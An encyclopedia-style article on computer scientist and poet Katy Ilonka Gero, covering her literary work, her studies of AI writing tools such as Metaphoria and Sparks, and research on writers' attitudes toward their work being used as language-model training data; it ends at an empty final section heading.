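# Katy Ilonka Gero: career, research on writers and AI, and literary work

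## Education, academic posts and literary work

Katy Ilonka Gero is a computer scientist, poet and essayist who studies how writers use language models and what they think about their writing being used to build them. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting likely next words, which it learns to do from a large body of existing text called training data. Gero works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the branch of computer science that studies how people use computers and designs systems based on the findings. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, and the Library Innovation Lab at Harvard both list Gero as a Lecturer in the School of Computer Science at the University of Sydney, a post roughly equivalent to an assistant professorship in the United States.

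### Education and research posts

Gero earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and spent four years as a data scientist in start-ups before moving into computer science. On *PhD Interest Form* (2025), a page for recruiting doctoral students in Sydney, Gero cites this history to encourage applicants from "unorthodox backgrounds". Gero also graduated from the School for Poetic Computation, a small New York school for people who make art with code. A Brown Institute for Media Innovation profile from the third year of Gero's doctorate at Columbia University, under Lydia Chilton, mentions this training.

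Gero began the doctorate wanting to find out what a program might learn from reading poetry that it could not learn from newspaper articles. In an essay for the magazine Catapult, Gero recalls Chilton arguing that research centred on people would be more exciting than research centred on programs, and maybe more challenging. By 2019 Gero had switched to writing programs that gave writers ideas, including a series of computer-generated thesauruses for different styles and domains.

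Gero's PhD thesis was *AI and the Writer: How Language Models Support Creative Writers*. Its title page is dated 2023 and its copyright line 2022. The Belfer Center's notice for a later Harvard talk, also called *AI and the Writer*, gives 2022 as the year Gero completed the PhD, so Gero probably finished the work that year and received the degree the next. The thesis deals with writing tasks that have an outside constraint, such as the logic of a metaphor or the facts of a technical topic, but still call for a surprising sentence. Gero built two tools for such tasks, Metaphoria for metaphors and Sparks for science writing, and then interviewed creative writers about when they would accept help from a machine. Gero and Chilton wrote the Sparks paper with Vivian Liu, a lab mate of Gero's, and the interview paper with Tao Long.

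In the introduction, Gero relates this work to the history of the word processor. The historian Matthew Kirschenbaum had studied how American novelists adopted it and found little to distinguish a novel typed on a laptop from one written longhand, though the machine had changed how people wrote. Gero suggests that language models may also change what people write, because they can propose an idea or comment on a draft, whereas earlier software mostly saved keystrokes. This was far from obvious when she wrote it, since researchers had tried for years to build systems that suggest the next sentence of a story, and writers kept finding the suggestions nonsensical or at odds with the plot.

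The US government's National Science Foundation, the Brown Institute and Amazon funded the research, according to a 2025 profile by the writers' organisation PEN America. The foundation gave Gero a Graduate Research Fellowship, which pays for doctoral study. Columbia and Stanford jointly run the Brown Institute to bring journalism and technology together. Amazon, which develops its own language models, provided an Amazon Research Award.

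After Columbia, Gero became a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard in the Variation Lab, Elena Glassman's group in the engineering school. In December 2023 the Library Innovation Lab, a research group at Harvard's law school library with which Glassman already had ties, announced that Gero was also joining it as a fellow. Gero planned to start by interviewing literary writers about the circumstances, if any, in which they would want their work in a model's training data. Gero then hoped to collect and release a dataset on terms the writers found appropriate and, time permitting, to train a model on it and compare its usefulness with that of existing models.

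The interviews led to a paper that Gero wrote with Glassman, Meera Desai, Carly Schnitzler, Nayun Eom and Jack Cushman. It received a Best Paper Award from CHI, the main human-computer interaction conference, which publishes peer-reviewed papers. Gero has continued to work on the idea of a model made on writers' own terms in workshops she runs with other writers and technologists.

Gero joined the University of Sydney in July 2025. The recruitment page from later that year lists three areas in which the new group wants students:

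- creative and community models, meaning models that the people they serve help to design, build and govern;
- the effect of language models on learning and on a writer's sense of owning a text, including the risk that people lose skills or think less critically;
- ways of opening models up to writers, for instance with influence functions, which estimate how much an output would change if a given training text had counted for slightly more or less.

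The last of these would matter a good deal to a novelist who wants to know whether a particular book influenced a model's paragraph. It is also hard to do well, because an output usually reflects slight influences from a very large number of texts.

Gero also spoke about community models in a keynote at AI and the Creative Condition, a two-day conference at Aarhus University in Denmark in March 2026. A writer who attended described in Kate's Newsletter an audience of computer scientists, neuroscientists, literary scholars and poets. *I Would Prefer Not to Be Publicly Shamed* (2026), an account of the conference in The Writing Platform, cites Gero's talk as one reason for a more hopeful view of writing with AI.

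### Poems and essays

In the thesis introduction, Gero also distinguishes two ways of writing with a machine. In 1920 the Dadaist Tristan Tzara composed poems by pulling words at random from a hat, and experimental writers like him may find any technology useful, however badly it handles language. The average journalist, poet or lyricist wants to write exceptionally well within the rules of a genre. Gero designed the research tools for journalists and lyricists, but much of Gero's own literary work is closer to Tzara's.

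Gero's early literary work included a Brooklyn Poets fellowship in the winter and spring of 2020, the Tin House Winter Workshop in 2021, and publications in magazines such as Electric Literature and Synaesthesia. During this period Gero was also working on a poetry manuscript called "whalefall". In the thesis acknowledgements, Gero thanks a poetry class, whose members called themselves Angel's Charlies, for the joy that made it possible to finish.

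Gero drew on the engineering degree in a 2020–2021 residency at CultureHub, a New York centre for art and technology, proposing to study feedback among the centre's artists and in its productions. In engineering, feedback means that a system measures its own result and corrects itself, as cruise control does when it adjusts the throttle to bring a car closer to the set speed. Artists adjust their work in a similar way, in response to teachers, peers, audiences or their own judgement. Gero wanted to know when such a loop keeps a process steady and when it leads to chaos, "or perhaps new paradigms of thought". Gero returned to feedback in the last chapter of the thesis, trying out GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a source of feedback on drafts and as a stand-in for a reader's response.

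The Catapult essay is the fullest statement of what Gero thinks computers are good for in poetry. It begins with Gero's irritation at a computer science paper, read early in the doctorate, about a program that wrote sonnets. The researchers had defined a sonnet as fourteen lines of loose iambic pentameter in a fixed rhyme scheme, with a full stop or comma at the end of each line. The program met the definition, but Gero found the poems lifeless. The researchers gave no sign of having considered the volta, the turn in a sonnet's argument, and most contemporary American sonnets do not rhyme. Gero's counterexample is Terrance Hayes, whose sonnets treat the form as a kind of confinement and push against it. The researchers wanted poems that readers could not tell from human ones, but in Gero's view they showed little interest in why people read poems.

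Gero found a better model in two poets who program and don't try to pass a machine's work off as a person's. Allison Parrish worked out how to represent the sound of a line of verse as a long list of numbers, which lets a program measure how far apart two lines are, add them together, or look for words that lie between them. For the book *Articulations*, Parrish took lines from public-domain poems, found those most alike in sound, and joined them in sequence, so the text drifts from one cluster of sounds to the next with little regard for sense. Lillian-Yvonne Bertram's *Travesty Generator* (2019) uses computer programs from the 1960s to make poems about brutality against Black people. The method suits the subject because an algorithm is a set of instructions that produces the same result each time people follow it, and Bertram sees racist violence as encoded in society in much the same way.

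Part of Gero's complaint was that computer-generated sonnets are weak, and that part has dated. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which cites three of Gero's papers, found that models can write at an expert level after further training on high-quality books. Better sonnets do not answer Gero's other charge, that computer scientists "parachute" into arts with long histories and succeed there without first learning to respect them. Years later, lack of respect was also one of the main grievances of the writers whom Gero interviewed about training data, though a sceptic could point out that Gero had held this view well before they voiced it.

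Gero reached a wider audience with the essay *AI Reveals the Most Human Parts of Writing*, which Wired published on 2 December 2022, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It opens with a novelist who is stuck halfway through a young adult fantasy book and asks an AI tool for the next paragraph. The tool's suggestions are never quite right, but some contain a beautiful sentence or a direction worth following.

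Several of Gero's poems are also programs. "Accumulation" appeared in the first issue of the html review, an annual journal of literature made for the web, and the journal's founder, Neely-Cohen (2022), introduced the poem as "a contemplative computational poem". Its lines float down the screen and pile up at the bottom. The code sets the pace, so readers cannot skim ahead, and Frieze's *The Online Publications Bridging Poetry and Code* (2023) singled out this demand for sustained attention as rare online. Gero also belongs to the collective that edits taper, a magazine of computational poetry founded by the poet and programmer Nick Montfort. Each piece in taper is limited to two kilobytes, or about two thousand characters.

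Nothing to Say Press published Gero's first book of poetry, *The Anxiety of Conception*, in 2025. The title resembles that of Harold Bloom's *The Anxiety of Influence* (1973), a well-known theory of how poets struggle with the poets they have read.

### Ensemble Park

Gero and Kyle Booten edit *Ensemble Park: A Journal of Human+Computer Writing*. Booten says it aims to document the rise of large language models and to respond critically to that rise. The editors want "risky and unexpected entanglements between human and machine intelligences", and they accept work made with older or simply different algorithms as readily as work made with the latest models. Booten calls the journal both a literary journal and a journal of "rogue" HCI research, a description that fits Gero's career in both fields. Contributors can try something on a machine and let readers judge the results, without having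 to describe a method and report findings that reviewers can check, as a CHI paper must.

The two editors approach the same software with nearly opposite aims. Gero's research tools are meant to help a writer who is stuck, while Booten likes writing to involve some friction. Booten's essays in the electronic book review include "Making Writing Harder" and "The Anxiety of Imitation". The latter discusses the "boringness" of creative Turing tests, which check whether readers can tell a machine's work from a person's, the standard the sonnet researchers had set themselves.

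The 2024 issue of *Ensemble Park* is 92 pages long. Neural's catalogue entry lists eleven contributors: Ian Hatcher, Joanna Zylinska, Hannes Bajohr, Kavi Duvvoori, Malthe Stavning Erslev, Mark Amerika, Monica Storss, John Cayley, christian faubel, Alyssa Moore and kathy wu. Some were working with computers long before language models became popular. Cayley has made digital poetry for decades, and Amerika became known for internet art in the 1990s.

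Gero's "Blank Page with Machine", published in the second issue of the html review (2023), is a good example of writing by a human and a computer together. Gero trained a language model on private writing and then composed the piece with it. Such a model learns which words tend to follow which in its training text. If that text is one person's private writing, the model's suggestions will lean towards that person's habits, phrases and preoccupations, though in combinations the person never wrote. In a note to the piece, Gero maintains that "the words are all my own" but describes having to face a "recombination of my thoughts in ways I could not control".

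This is very different from asking a commercial chatbot for a poem, because the writer knows and chose what is in the training data and doesn't need anyone else's permission to use it. It is less clear whether every word is Gero's own. One person's papers are rarely enough to teach a program fluent English, so the usual method is to take a model already trained on a large amount of other people's text and train it a little further. If Gero worked that way, the poem has Gero's voice but draws much of its grammar and vocabulary from other people's writing.

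## Studies of AI writing tools at Columbia and Harvard

Gero's research on writing tools began with metaphor, which poets, journalists and science teachers use and which is hard to do well. In *Challenges in Finding Metaphorical Connections* (2018), Gero and Chilton asked people to write four-line poems on metaphors such as "death is a rose" or "anger is wood", and only 24% of the poems made the connection successfully. Gero and Chilton decided to help writers with finding these connections, a small part of the job, whereas earlier systems had suggested whole sentences.

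### Suggesting metaphors

Gero and Chilton (2019), in *Metaphoria*, describe a website where a writer enters an idea, picks an object to compare it with, and gets a list of possible connections between the two. It contains no language model. Given "envy is a bell", it works as follows:

1. The program looks up "bell" in ConceptNet, a free database of everyday facts, and collects things that a bell has (a clapper, a mouth), things people use it for (alerting someone) and things it can do (make noise).
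2. It ranks these features by how close they are in meaning to "envy". For this it uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words that occur in similar contexts. "Getting attention" ranks high for envy and "playing music" ranks low.
3. It drops any feature that nearly repeats an earlier one, such as "getting people's attention" after "get attention".
4. It reorders the rest by emotional tone, because embeddings often put opposites close together. The program compares the score for "envy" on a scale from negative to positive with the average score of the words in each feature, and puts the closest matches first.
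5. It fits each feature into a sentence, such as "envy is used for making noise like a bell", and shows the writer up to ten.

The ranking in the second step uses a version of Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far the words in one phrase must move to match those in another. It is the smallest possible sum of T(i,j) × c(i,j), where c(i,j) is the distance between word i in the first phrase and word j in the second, and T(i,j) is the share of word i that moves to word j. When the second phrase is the single word "envy", every word in the feature must move to it, so the result depends only on how far each of those words is from "envy".

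Writers can also expand a suggestion into something more specific. The noise of a bell has reverberation, for example, and envy has lasting bitterness.

Two writers with master's degrees in creative writing judged the suggestions that Metaphoria and two earlier systems made for 12 pairs of words. They marked 82% of Metaphoria's suggestions as specific to the pair, compared with 47% and 43% for the other two systems. One of the earlier systems did as well as Metaphoria at producing metaphors that made sense and that readers could picture. When the two judges disagreed, the researchers kept the higher mark, which raised the scores of all three systems.

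Sixteen undergraduates then wrote about six pairs, three with Metaphoria and three without. Twelve used its suggestions. Of the other four, three found them nonsensical or too literal, and one ignored them to show that she could write a creative metaphor on her own. Some students developed ideas far from the original suggestion. One read "Gratitude is for bathing like a stream", wondered how big a stream is, and ended up comparing gratitude to water in a gutter during a rainstorm, which can run dry before anyone notices.

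Gero and Chilton worried that a shared list of suggestions would make everyone write the same thing. For four of the six pairs, they found no significant difference in variety between texts written with and without the tool. One pair showed more variety with the tool and one showed less. These results are encouraging, but each comparison involved only eight texts written with the tool and eight without, too few to reliably detect a moderate loss of variety.

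Three published poets also wrote with Metaphoria for about half an hour each. The first called it "a calculator for words" and used it to finish lines already started. The second got the suggestion "she is used for currency and jewelry" and thought it was an amazing line, but was uneasy because it changed the poem's direction. The third typed in dozens of words, some overheard in the coffee shop where the session took place, and arranged the results into a poem.

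Four of the undergraduates also felt the results were less their own, especially those who thought the suggestions were good. Yet everyone in both groups said they were happy to take ideas and edits from teachers and peers. If these findings are right, better suggestions alone will not make writers more willing to use a tool. Gero spent much of the next four years on this problem.

How people respond to a machine also depends on what they think it can do. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues studied this in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (2020), using a game in which a program called WordBot gave one-word hints and a person guessed the word. WordBot was competent but odd. Its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". Eleven people played while thinking aloud, and some of them blamed themselves when a hint made no sense.

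In a larger online study with 89 players, those who won less often were more likely to believe that WordBot remembered earlier rounds and adjusted its hints to wrong guesses. It had no memory of earlier rounds and rarely adjusted its hints. People who played ten rounds understood it no better than people who played five. The study does not show whether understanding WordBot helped people win or winning helped them understand it. The paper lists Gero under Columbia and the eleven other authors under IBM but does not mention an internship, so it is unclear whether the project began as one.

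### Prompts for science writers

*Sparks* (Gero, Liu and Chilton, 2021) moved from metaphors to science writing and from word embeddings to a language model. It focused on "tweetorials", explanations of about 500 words that researchers post on Twitter for the general public. In a first study, ten computer science students tried to write an opening tweet after a tutorial on how to do it. Nine said the hardest part was making the topic interesting. The students also tended to have the same ideas. Everyone who wrote about HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, used Google or Twitter as the example.

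The researchers generated "sparks", short sentences about the topic that might give a writer an idea. They used GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Larger models existed, but they were slower, more expensive and already controversial, so the team wanted the smallest model that could do this.

A writer entered a topic and a field and chose one of ten sentence openings, which the model then completed. The openings came from theories of how stories and explanations work, and covered things such as causes ("{topic} happen because"), purposes ("{topic} is used for") and the people involved ("{topic} is studied by"). The program also began each prompt with a sentence naming the field. Without it, a prompt about "natural language generation" was likely to produce text about linguistics when the writer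 meant the branch of computer science.

A program that picks only the most probable word sequences from a language model tends to produce vague, repetitive sentences, while random choice gives more variety but less sense. Gero's team raised the probabilities of rarer words. After "cryptography is used by", for example, this made "governments" and "Bitcoin" more likely but left the probabilities of "many" and "both" unchanged. The team also considered only the 50 highest-ranked words at each step and made every spark for a prompt begin with a different word.

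Experts rated the resulting sentences for coherence on a scale from 0 to 4. The sentences were better than those from a standard method but not as good as those written by students in the field. They averaged 3.7 on computer security and 2.1 on automata theory, with no obvious reason for the gap. The opening words sometimes made a bigger difference. For dynein, a family of proteins that cells use for movement, the opening "One attribute of dynein is" scored 3, while "Dynein happens because" scored almost 0.

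Thirteen graduate students from five disciplines, including climate science and public health, then had 15 to 20 minutes to write the start of a tweetorial on a topic from their own research. They generated an average of 17 sparks each and marked about five as useful. Gero had expected the sparks to supply new ideas, and six students mentioned ideas or angles, but seven valued help with phrasing something they already knew. One spark defined a deprivation index in a single sentence, and a public health student said that writing the definition alone would have taken three sentences and some editing. The sparks reminded four students of what an ordinary reader might assume. For instance, a sociology student writing about measuring sexism kept getting sentences about sexist attitudes, which she did not study but realised she would have to address.

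The failures were partly due to the early model, GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Five students got sparks about the wrong meaning of their topic, such as government regulation instead of the psychological theory of "regulatory fit", and three reported factual errors. These mistakes are now mostly of historical interest. The help with phrasing probably matters more today, since later models are much better at it. Nobody in the study wrote without the tool for comparison and nobody judged the finished texts, so the results show what the students found helpful but not whether they wrote better.

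Most of the students did not worry about ownership, often because they knew the material well or regarded it as public knowledge. One climate scientist used three sparks in a row almost unchanged. But several students worried about accidental plagiarism because they did not know where the model's sentences came from.

### When writers accept a machine's help

Gero had already seen people respond to the same kind of suggestion in nearly opposite ways. In *Social Dynamics of AI Support in Creative Writing*, Gero, Long and Chilton (2023) asked writers about help in general instead of testing tools. They interviewed 20 people between March and August 2022, including poets, essayists, novelists and a television comedy writer. Six used Sudowrite, a commercial program for fiction writers built on a large language model. The others responded to imaginary programs that could help as well as a peer.

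The researchers sorted what they heard under three headings: what a writer wants help with, how the writer sees the helper, and what the writer values about writing. The first largely follows a psychological model by Linda Flower and John Hayes, who in 1981 divided writing into planning, "translating" thoughts into words, and reviewing. Gero's team added motivation, because writers often asked for feedback when they wanted encouragement. *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023), a study of professional writers, used the Flower and Hayes model to design its writing interface.

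For planning and reviewing, the writers turned to spouses, siblings, old school friends, workshop members and editors, and they chose carefully. One sent stories to her brother when she wanted to know how they would read to another Indian person, and sent stories about girlhood to a friend who also wrote about it. A novelist swapped plot ideas with her teenage son. None of the writers described asking another person to help get words onto the page. For that they relied on a computer or on private methods, such as writing standing up or looking through a thesaurus.

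Unlike a friend, a program was always available, and asking it for help did not use up anyone's goodwill. Some writers also felt less exposed, and one said that using a program "almost feels like me being in conversation with myself". But a program had no life experience that would make its opinion on a particular story worth seeking. One poet worried that a supposedly universal reader would in practice read like a straight white man.

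Values explain much of the remaining disagreement. One poet thought letting a computer write the ending of a poem would be cheating, while another writer wanted suggested endings because even the bad ones would help rule things out. One novelist felt getting through writer's block was part of being a writer and would not ask anyone for help with it. A Sudowrite user was glad to be rid of the block but considered inventing the story "a very human process". The comedy writer found a machine's predictability useful because a joke it also came up with was not good enough. None of the writers wanted a helper, human or machine, to lead the work.

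This suggests that a tool may get a poor review because it offers help with the part of writing that a given writer cares about most. The differences did not separate amateurs from professionals. Most of the evidence concerns what people expected to feel, since 14 of the 20 did not use Sudowrite, and those expectations could be wrong. One historical novelist was sure that readers could tell when an author was inauthentic, but a mystery writer who used Sudowrite said her test readers never noticed, and some praised phrases that the program had written.

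Gero made the same argument to the general public in the Wired essay. The stuck novelist in its opening closely resembles one of the Sudowrite users, who had talked about pounding her head against the wall and flipping through other books for inspiration. Gero argues that writers had previously been able to get fluent paragraphs on any topic only from another writer, and now had a "half-decent writing buddy" that did not ask for credit. They would therefore have to decide which parts of writing they would happily give up, which parts give them joy, and what they "hold most dear". On this view, the parts writers refuse to hand over are the most human ones, and will differ from writer to writer.

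### Reading many outputs at once

A language model can give many different responses to the same prompt, but a chat window usually shows one at a time. At Harvard, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues worked on ways to read tens or hundreds of responses together (*Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, 2024). They first interviewed eight people who worked with language models, including doctors, artists and start-up founders. All eight read responses by hand because they found automatic scores useless for their purposes. One founder had printed and read a thousand responses.

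The team built an interface that shows every response in full, so that readers can decide which differences matter. The simplest of its five views arranges the responses in a grid, for instance with one model per column. Another highlights passages that recur word for word, and a third highlights the most distinctive words in each response. The last two use a new method, Positional Diction Clustering, which finds sentences that serve the same purpose in different responses. It compares every pair of sentences and groups those that share many words and occur at a similar point in their responses. At least 70% of the sentences in a group must come from different responses.

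For the prompt "Explain how a lightbulb works to a 12 year old," one view gives all the sentences about how gas makes the filament last longer the same colour, wherever they appear in the grid. The other view puts matching sentences directly under one another and greys out the words they repeat, so the differences are easy to see.

Twenty-four graduate students compared this interface with a plain list whose sections they could open and close. The first task was to choose and edit one of nine rewrites of an email. The new interface made no measurable difference, and some students found seeing all nine emails together overwhelming. The second task was to list differences between 25 responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 25 from its GPT-4. The students found significantly more differences with the new interface, and most thought it made the task easier. They also worked longer with it, 9.7 minutes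 against 8.8, and people who spent more time found more differences, so the interface may have helped partly by keeping them from giving up.

In eight further case studies, people brought their own tasks. One writer asked a model to answer questions as the philosopher Hegel or as a secret agent, and could see from the colours whether it portrayed the character consistently. A journalist found that a prompt failed once in 50 attempts, which a few attempts would probably not have shown. Poetry was harder to analyse, and one participant's poems and stories varied so much that the clustering highlighted nothing. The view of distinctive words picked out unusual words, but the writer was looking for "strong choices". Methods that depend on shared wording tend to work worst where writers most want variety. *Evalet* (2025), a later system, breaks responses into fragments and compares what each fragment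 does, so it depends less on how closely whole responses match.

### Writers who already use AI

Gero's interviews ended before ChatGPT came out. *From Pen to Prompt* (Guo, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, 2024) is a useful check on them because it is based on interviews with 18 creative writers who had already worked with AI for months or years. The researchers held the interviews between November 2023 and July 2024 and watched nearly all of the writers at work for about half an hour; one sent a recording instead.

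Gero's main claim about values holds up well, since these writers also decided where to use AI according to what they cared about, and they also disagreed. Two valued ownership equally, but one refused to include any sentence from a model, while the other used them freely and felt like a director working with an actor. Another let AI devise the main plot of a book to save time, felt the book was less her own, and used less AI on the next one. The idea of a spark also holds up, since writers still got ideas from output they disliked. One poet preferred the mistakes because anything slightly odd "kind of rings in the air".

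Each poet in Gero and Chilton's Metaphoria study seemed to have one way of thinking about the tool. But Guo and colleagues found that a writer could treat AI as a tool, a fellow writer and an editor within a single session, which suggests that the roles Gero and Chilton saw are less stable than they seemed. Half an hour with unfamiliar software may have been too short for the poets to change their minds.

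There is less support for a design idea in Gero's 2023 paper, that writers might worry less about authenticity if a system could imitate their style accurately. A novelist in the later study used such a system and attributed 30% to 35% of the work to the AI, partly because it was "so good at mimicking the style". This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with how the second poet and some of the undergraduates felt about Metaphoria's best suggestions.

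Most of the writers in Gero's study had only imagined a capable machine, but about half of those whom Guo and colleagues later observed used one to produce sentences, scenes or entire chapters. Some did so because of money or health more than any belief about creativity. A novelist paid by the word needed to publish quickly, and another with carpal tunnel syndrome had considered hiring a ghostwriter. Gero's interviewees had expected to feel less judged by a computer than by a friend, but some regular users in the later study feared the judgement of other people, and one felt like "an imposter" for using AI at all.

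The later study left out writers who reject AI, so it cannot show whether their reasons have changed. Models have also improved greatly since the interviews ended. The study does suggest that if rough output can be useful, some writers may be able to use smaller models instead of the big commercial systems. Smaller models are easier to train on work whose authors have agreed to it. Many of the 18 writers had misgivings about where their tools' training data came from and whether anyone had paid its authors, but they weighed these against the need to get work done and kept using the tools.

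## What writers and scholars say about their work as training data

Gero became interested in where language models get their text while investigating training data as an intern at IBM, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3. Gero found that many models had learned from creative writing. In *The Language Meadow*, an essay for the Australian arts publisher un Projects, Gero lists bestsellers, "mid-list novels", memoirs and contemporary poetry collections.

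In 2023 Gero and five co-authors published a short article in Nature Machine Intelligence about the "incentive gap" in data work. AI researchers often call for more care in collecting, curating and analysing data, but they do less of this work than its advocates would like, partly because institutions and colleagues give them little credit for it. The article proposed that computer scientists present data work as technically rigorous, so that it could become part of research the field already values, such as inventing new models. At Harvard, Gero turned to the people who had written the text used as training data.

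### Interviews with 33 writers

In *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (2025), Gero, Desai and colleagues studied how writers think about their work being used as training data and under what conditions, if any, they would agree to it. They interviewed 33 writers in the United States and Canada for about an hour each. Two-thirds wrote fiction, nearly half wrote poetry, and most worked in more than one genre. Eleven earned most of their income from creative writing. Most had tried language models, but only eight used them regularly.

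The researchers used grounded theory, a method of analysing interviews in which researchers draw categories from what people say and revise them as they do more interviews. They revised their interview questions five times. Early on, they noticed that some writers cared a great deal about whether a company, a university or a non-profit was collecting the text, so they added a question about it.

The researchers also asked the writers about hypothetical cases. In one, a company charges a subscription for a model it trained on several of the writer's books, none of them free online. The interviewer could then change who built the model, such as a university using it only for research or a non-profit offering it free to everyone. Other versions changed what people used the model for, such as writing cover letters, writing poems or diagnosing rare diseases. Because the books stayed the same,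 the answers could help separate objections to training from objections to whoever was doing it. The paper does not count how many writers changed their minds between cases, so it is a better guide to the range of their reasons than to how common each one was.

### What the writers valued

The team sorted the writers' reasoning into three principles about writing and three expectations about how the world works. One principle is the "creative chain", the idea that writers learn from and build on one another's work. The phrase comes from a professional novelist who loves seeing people make things based on the novelist's books. The same novelist emailed their agent as soon as they found one of their books in Books3, a collection of pirated books used to train language models.

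The writers compared training with more familiar kinds of reuse, such as film adaptations, fan fiction and students copying a teacher's style. They expected those to bring payment, credit, some control, or at least the knowledge that another person had read and admired the work. Books3 brought them none of these. Some writers still liked the idea of contributing. A novelist who had never used a language model thought influencing one might be a better claim to a place in history than an encyclopedia entry. Two writers from under-represented racial backgrounds were keen to add their work, one because the models needed more diversity. A Black writer feared instead that blending everyone's work would promote a supposedly raceless art that served white people in power.

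The second principle is respect, which professional writers tended to equate with payment. One said that NASA would have to pay a lot to hire an expert for the space programme, and saw no reason why a technology company should get a novelist's expertise for free. For others, respect meant care with what the writing contained. One writer described as "literal haunting" the way a colleague's words about the person who had committed assaults, recounted in the colleague's nonfiction book, now remain in models trained on it.

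Gero later came across a similar problem in an AI company's advertisement for a "Writing Specialist", which the un Projects essay describes. The company wanted novelists with major publishing deals and sales of more than 50,000 copies, and offered US$40 an hour. Gero found it insulting, but wondered whether $4,000 an hour would have helped.

The third principle is the human element. A romance novelist said that a favourite book had shaped the best one she had written, but that the influence was "still coming through me", whereas ChatGPT would only mimic her. Writers who used language models in their work also saw a difference. One rejected the word "collaboration" on the grounds that the model has no will, a view that is hard to reconcile with the phrase "writing buddy" in Gero's Wired essay. When the interviewees talked about audiences or readers, they always meant people.

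### What they expected to happen

All 33 writers felt they had little control. A fantasy novelist would have considered consenting if nobody could use the model to write competing novels, but assumed that people would lie about what they were writing. The agent of the novelist whose work was in Books3 replied that they had received the same email dozens of times that week, and that there was no way to opt out and no legal recourse.

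The writers disagreed about the future of the industry. One had seen the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stop taking submissions because it was receiving so many AI-generated stories, which hurt new writers most. A romance novelist had asked a financial adviser how soon she could retire, since she expected many people to be able to do her job. Another romance novelist thought commercially successful writers had little to fear because readers wanted their particular voices. Few interviewees expected to lose money themselves.

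The size of the training data also made it hard for writers to say what anyone owed them. One journalist imagined that a fair share might be 23 cents and did not want a cheque for that amount. The fantasy novelist liked the idea of credit but doubted that anyone would read a list of 864,000 contributors. Several writers found every way of respecting writers so impractical that they stopped paying attention to language models.

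Gero and colleagues conclude that power imbalances troubled the writers more than the technology did. This conclusion is well supported, because the writers' answers varied with the model's owner and purpose even though the method of training was the same. Several would happily have contributed to a model that supported literacy or helped people with little access to education. Many distinguished between companies that could afford to pay and non-profits that could not. Most trusted only other writers to look after their interests. The paper compares the situation to colonial extraction, borrowing the term "data colonialism" from Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias.

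The conclusion fits the complaints about consent and payment better than it fits some of the other complaints. One essayist had written throughout a series of gender transitions and trusted readers to see when each piece was written. The essayist feared that a model would strip out that context and that people could use the results against the essayist's community. The same could happen with a non-profit's model. People could also use a free model to flood a magazine with stories at least as easily as one that charges a subscription.

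### How much one book counts

The paper tries to show how small a single writer's contribution is, but gets the figure wrong. It puts a book of 100,000 words at 0.1 megabytes (MB) and gives its share of GPT-3's 700 gigabytes of training text as 0.0000001%. This allows only one byte per word. A byte holds about one character of English, and an average word with the space after it takes about six, so the book is nearer 0.6 MB. The paper also prints a fraction as a percentage, since 0.1 MB divided by 700,000 MB is about 0.0000001, or 0.00001%. The corrected sum is:

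0.6 MB ÷ 700,000 MB ≈ 0.0000009, or about 0.00009%

A book's share is therefore more than 800 times what the paper states, but still less than one in a million. The writers' reasoning holds, because it depended only on the share being tiny. One of them, a novelist and journalist, guessed at being one author in a million. That was close, since GPT-3's training text would fill about 1.2 million books of this length.

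A book's tiny share of the training data could still justify a larger payment. At 23 cents a book, a company would pay about $270,000 for everything GPT-3 learned from, which is very little for a valuable commercial product. A book's size in megabytes is also a poor measure of its usefulness. Gero and colleagues cite experiments in which book-length writing was among the most valuable training data. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, point out that the most popular datasets have included substantial collections of novels since the first version of GPT. A company would probably not notice the loss of one novel, but might well notice the loss of all of them. Writers therefore have much more bargaining power as a group than as individuals. The novelist who guessed at a million authors similarly suggested a tax or a system of grants to offset the disruption to the whole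 profession.

### A survey of academic authors

Scholars have different reasons for publishing, and many earn little from their books. In late 2024 the MIT Press asked about 6,000 of its authors whether they would support licensing their books for AI training, and on what terms. More than 850 replied. Brand, Carrera and colleagues, including Gero, reported the results in two posts on The Scholarly Kitchen in August 2025.

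| Position on training | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Open to licensing, or in favour of it, under certain conditions | 50% |
| Ambivalent or undecided | about 10% |
| In favour without consent or payment, if the model credits authors | 3% |
| In favour of entirely unregulated use | 3% |

The posts give no figure for outright opponents, but about a third of the authors remain if these groups do not overlap. Some of their answers were blunt, including "HELL NO". The posts also report that a "clear majority" supported well-planned partnerships between academic publishers and AI developers, but that term is too strong for 50%, or for 56% with the two smallest groups added. Amy Brand directs the MIT Press, which ran the survey to guide its own licensing decisions.

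Creative writers who earned a living from their work had mostly asked for money. The scholars wanted payment too, though their ideas of a fair price ranged from pennies to hundreds of thousands of dollars a book. Many also wanted the publisher to benefit. But the posts describe attribution as "non-negotiable". Scholars use citations to show where a claim comes from and let others check it, so a model that learns from a book without citing it removes part of what makes the book useful to them.

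Brand and colleagues recommend that publishers license a book only if its author has opted in, at least until the long-term effects are clearer. They reason that under an opt-out system, people who cannot find the form end up consenting by default. They also want short deals, renegotiated every two years or so, because the technology is changing quickly. They want publishers to require attribution and to favour systems that retrieve text over those that train on it.

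During training, a program slightly adjusts billions of numbers in response to each piece of text, and the finished model keeps no record of which text caused which adjustment. In retrieval-augmented generation, the books stay in a separate collection. When a user asks a question, the program searches the collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Because the program retrieves specific passages, it can cite them. If a deal ends, the publisher can also have a book removed from the collection, whereas removing its influence from a trained model is very difficult.

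A retrieval system that cites passages would suit a historian whose argument a student wants to look up. It would do less for a poet, who is more likely to influence a model's rhythm or tone than to supply a passage it could cite. Such a system also needs a model that can already write, and that model was trained on other people's text.

### Whether writers have any recourse

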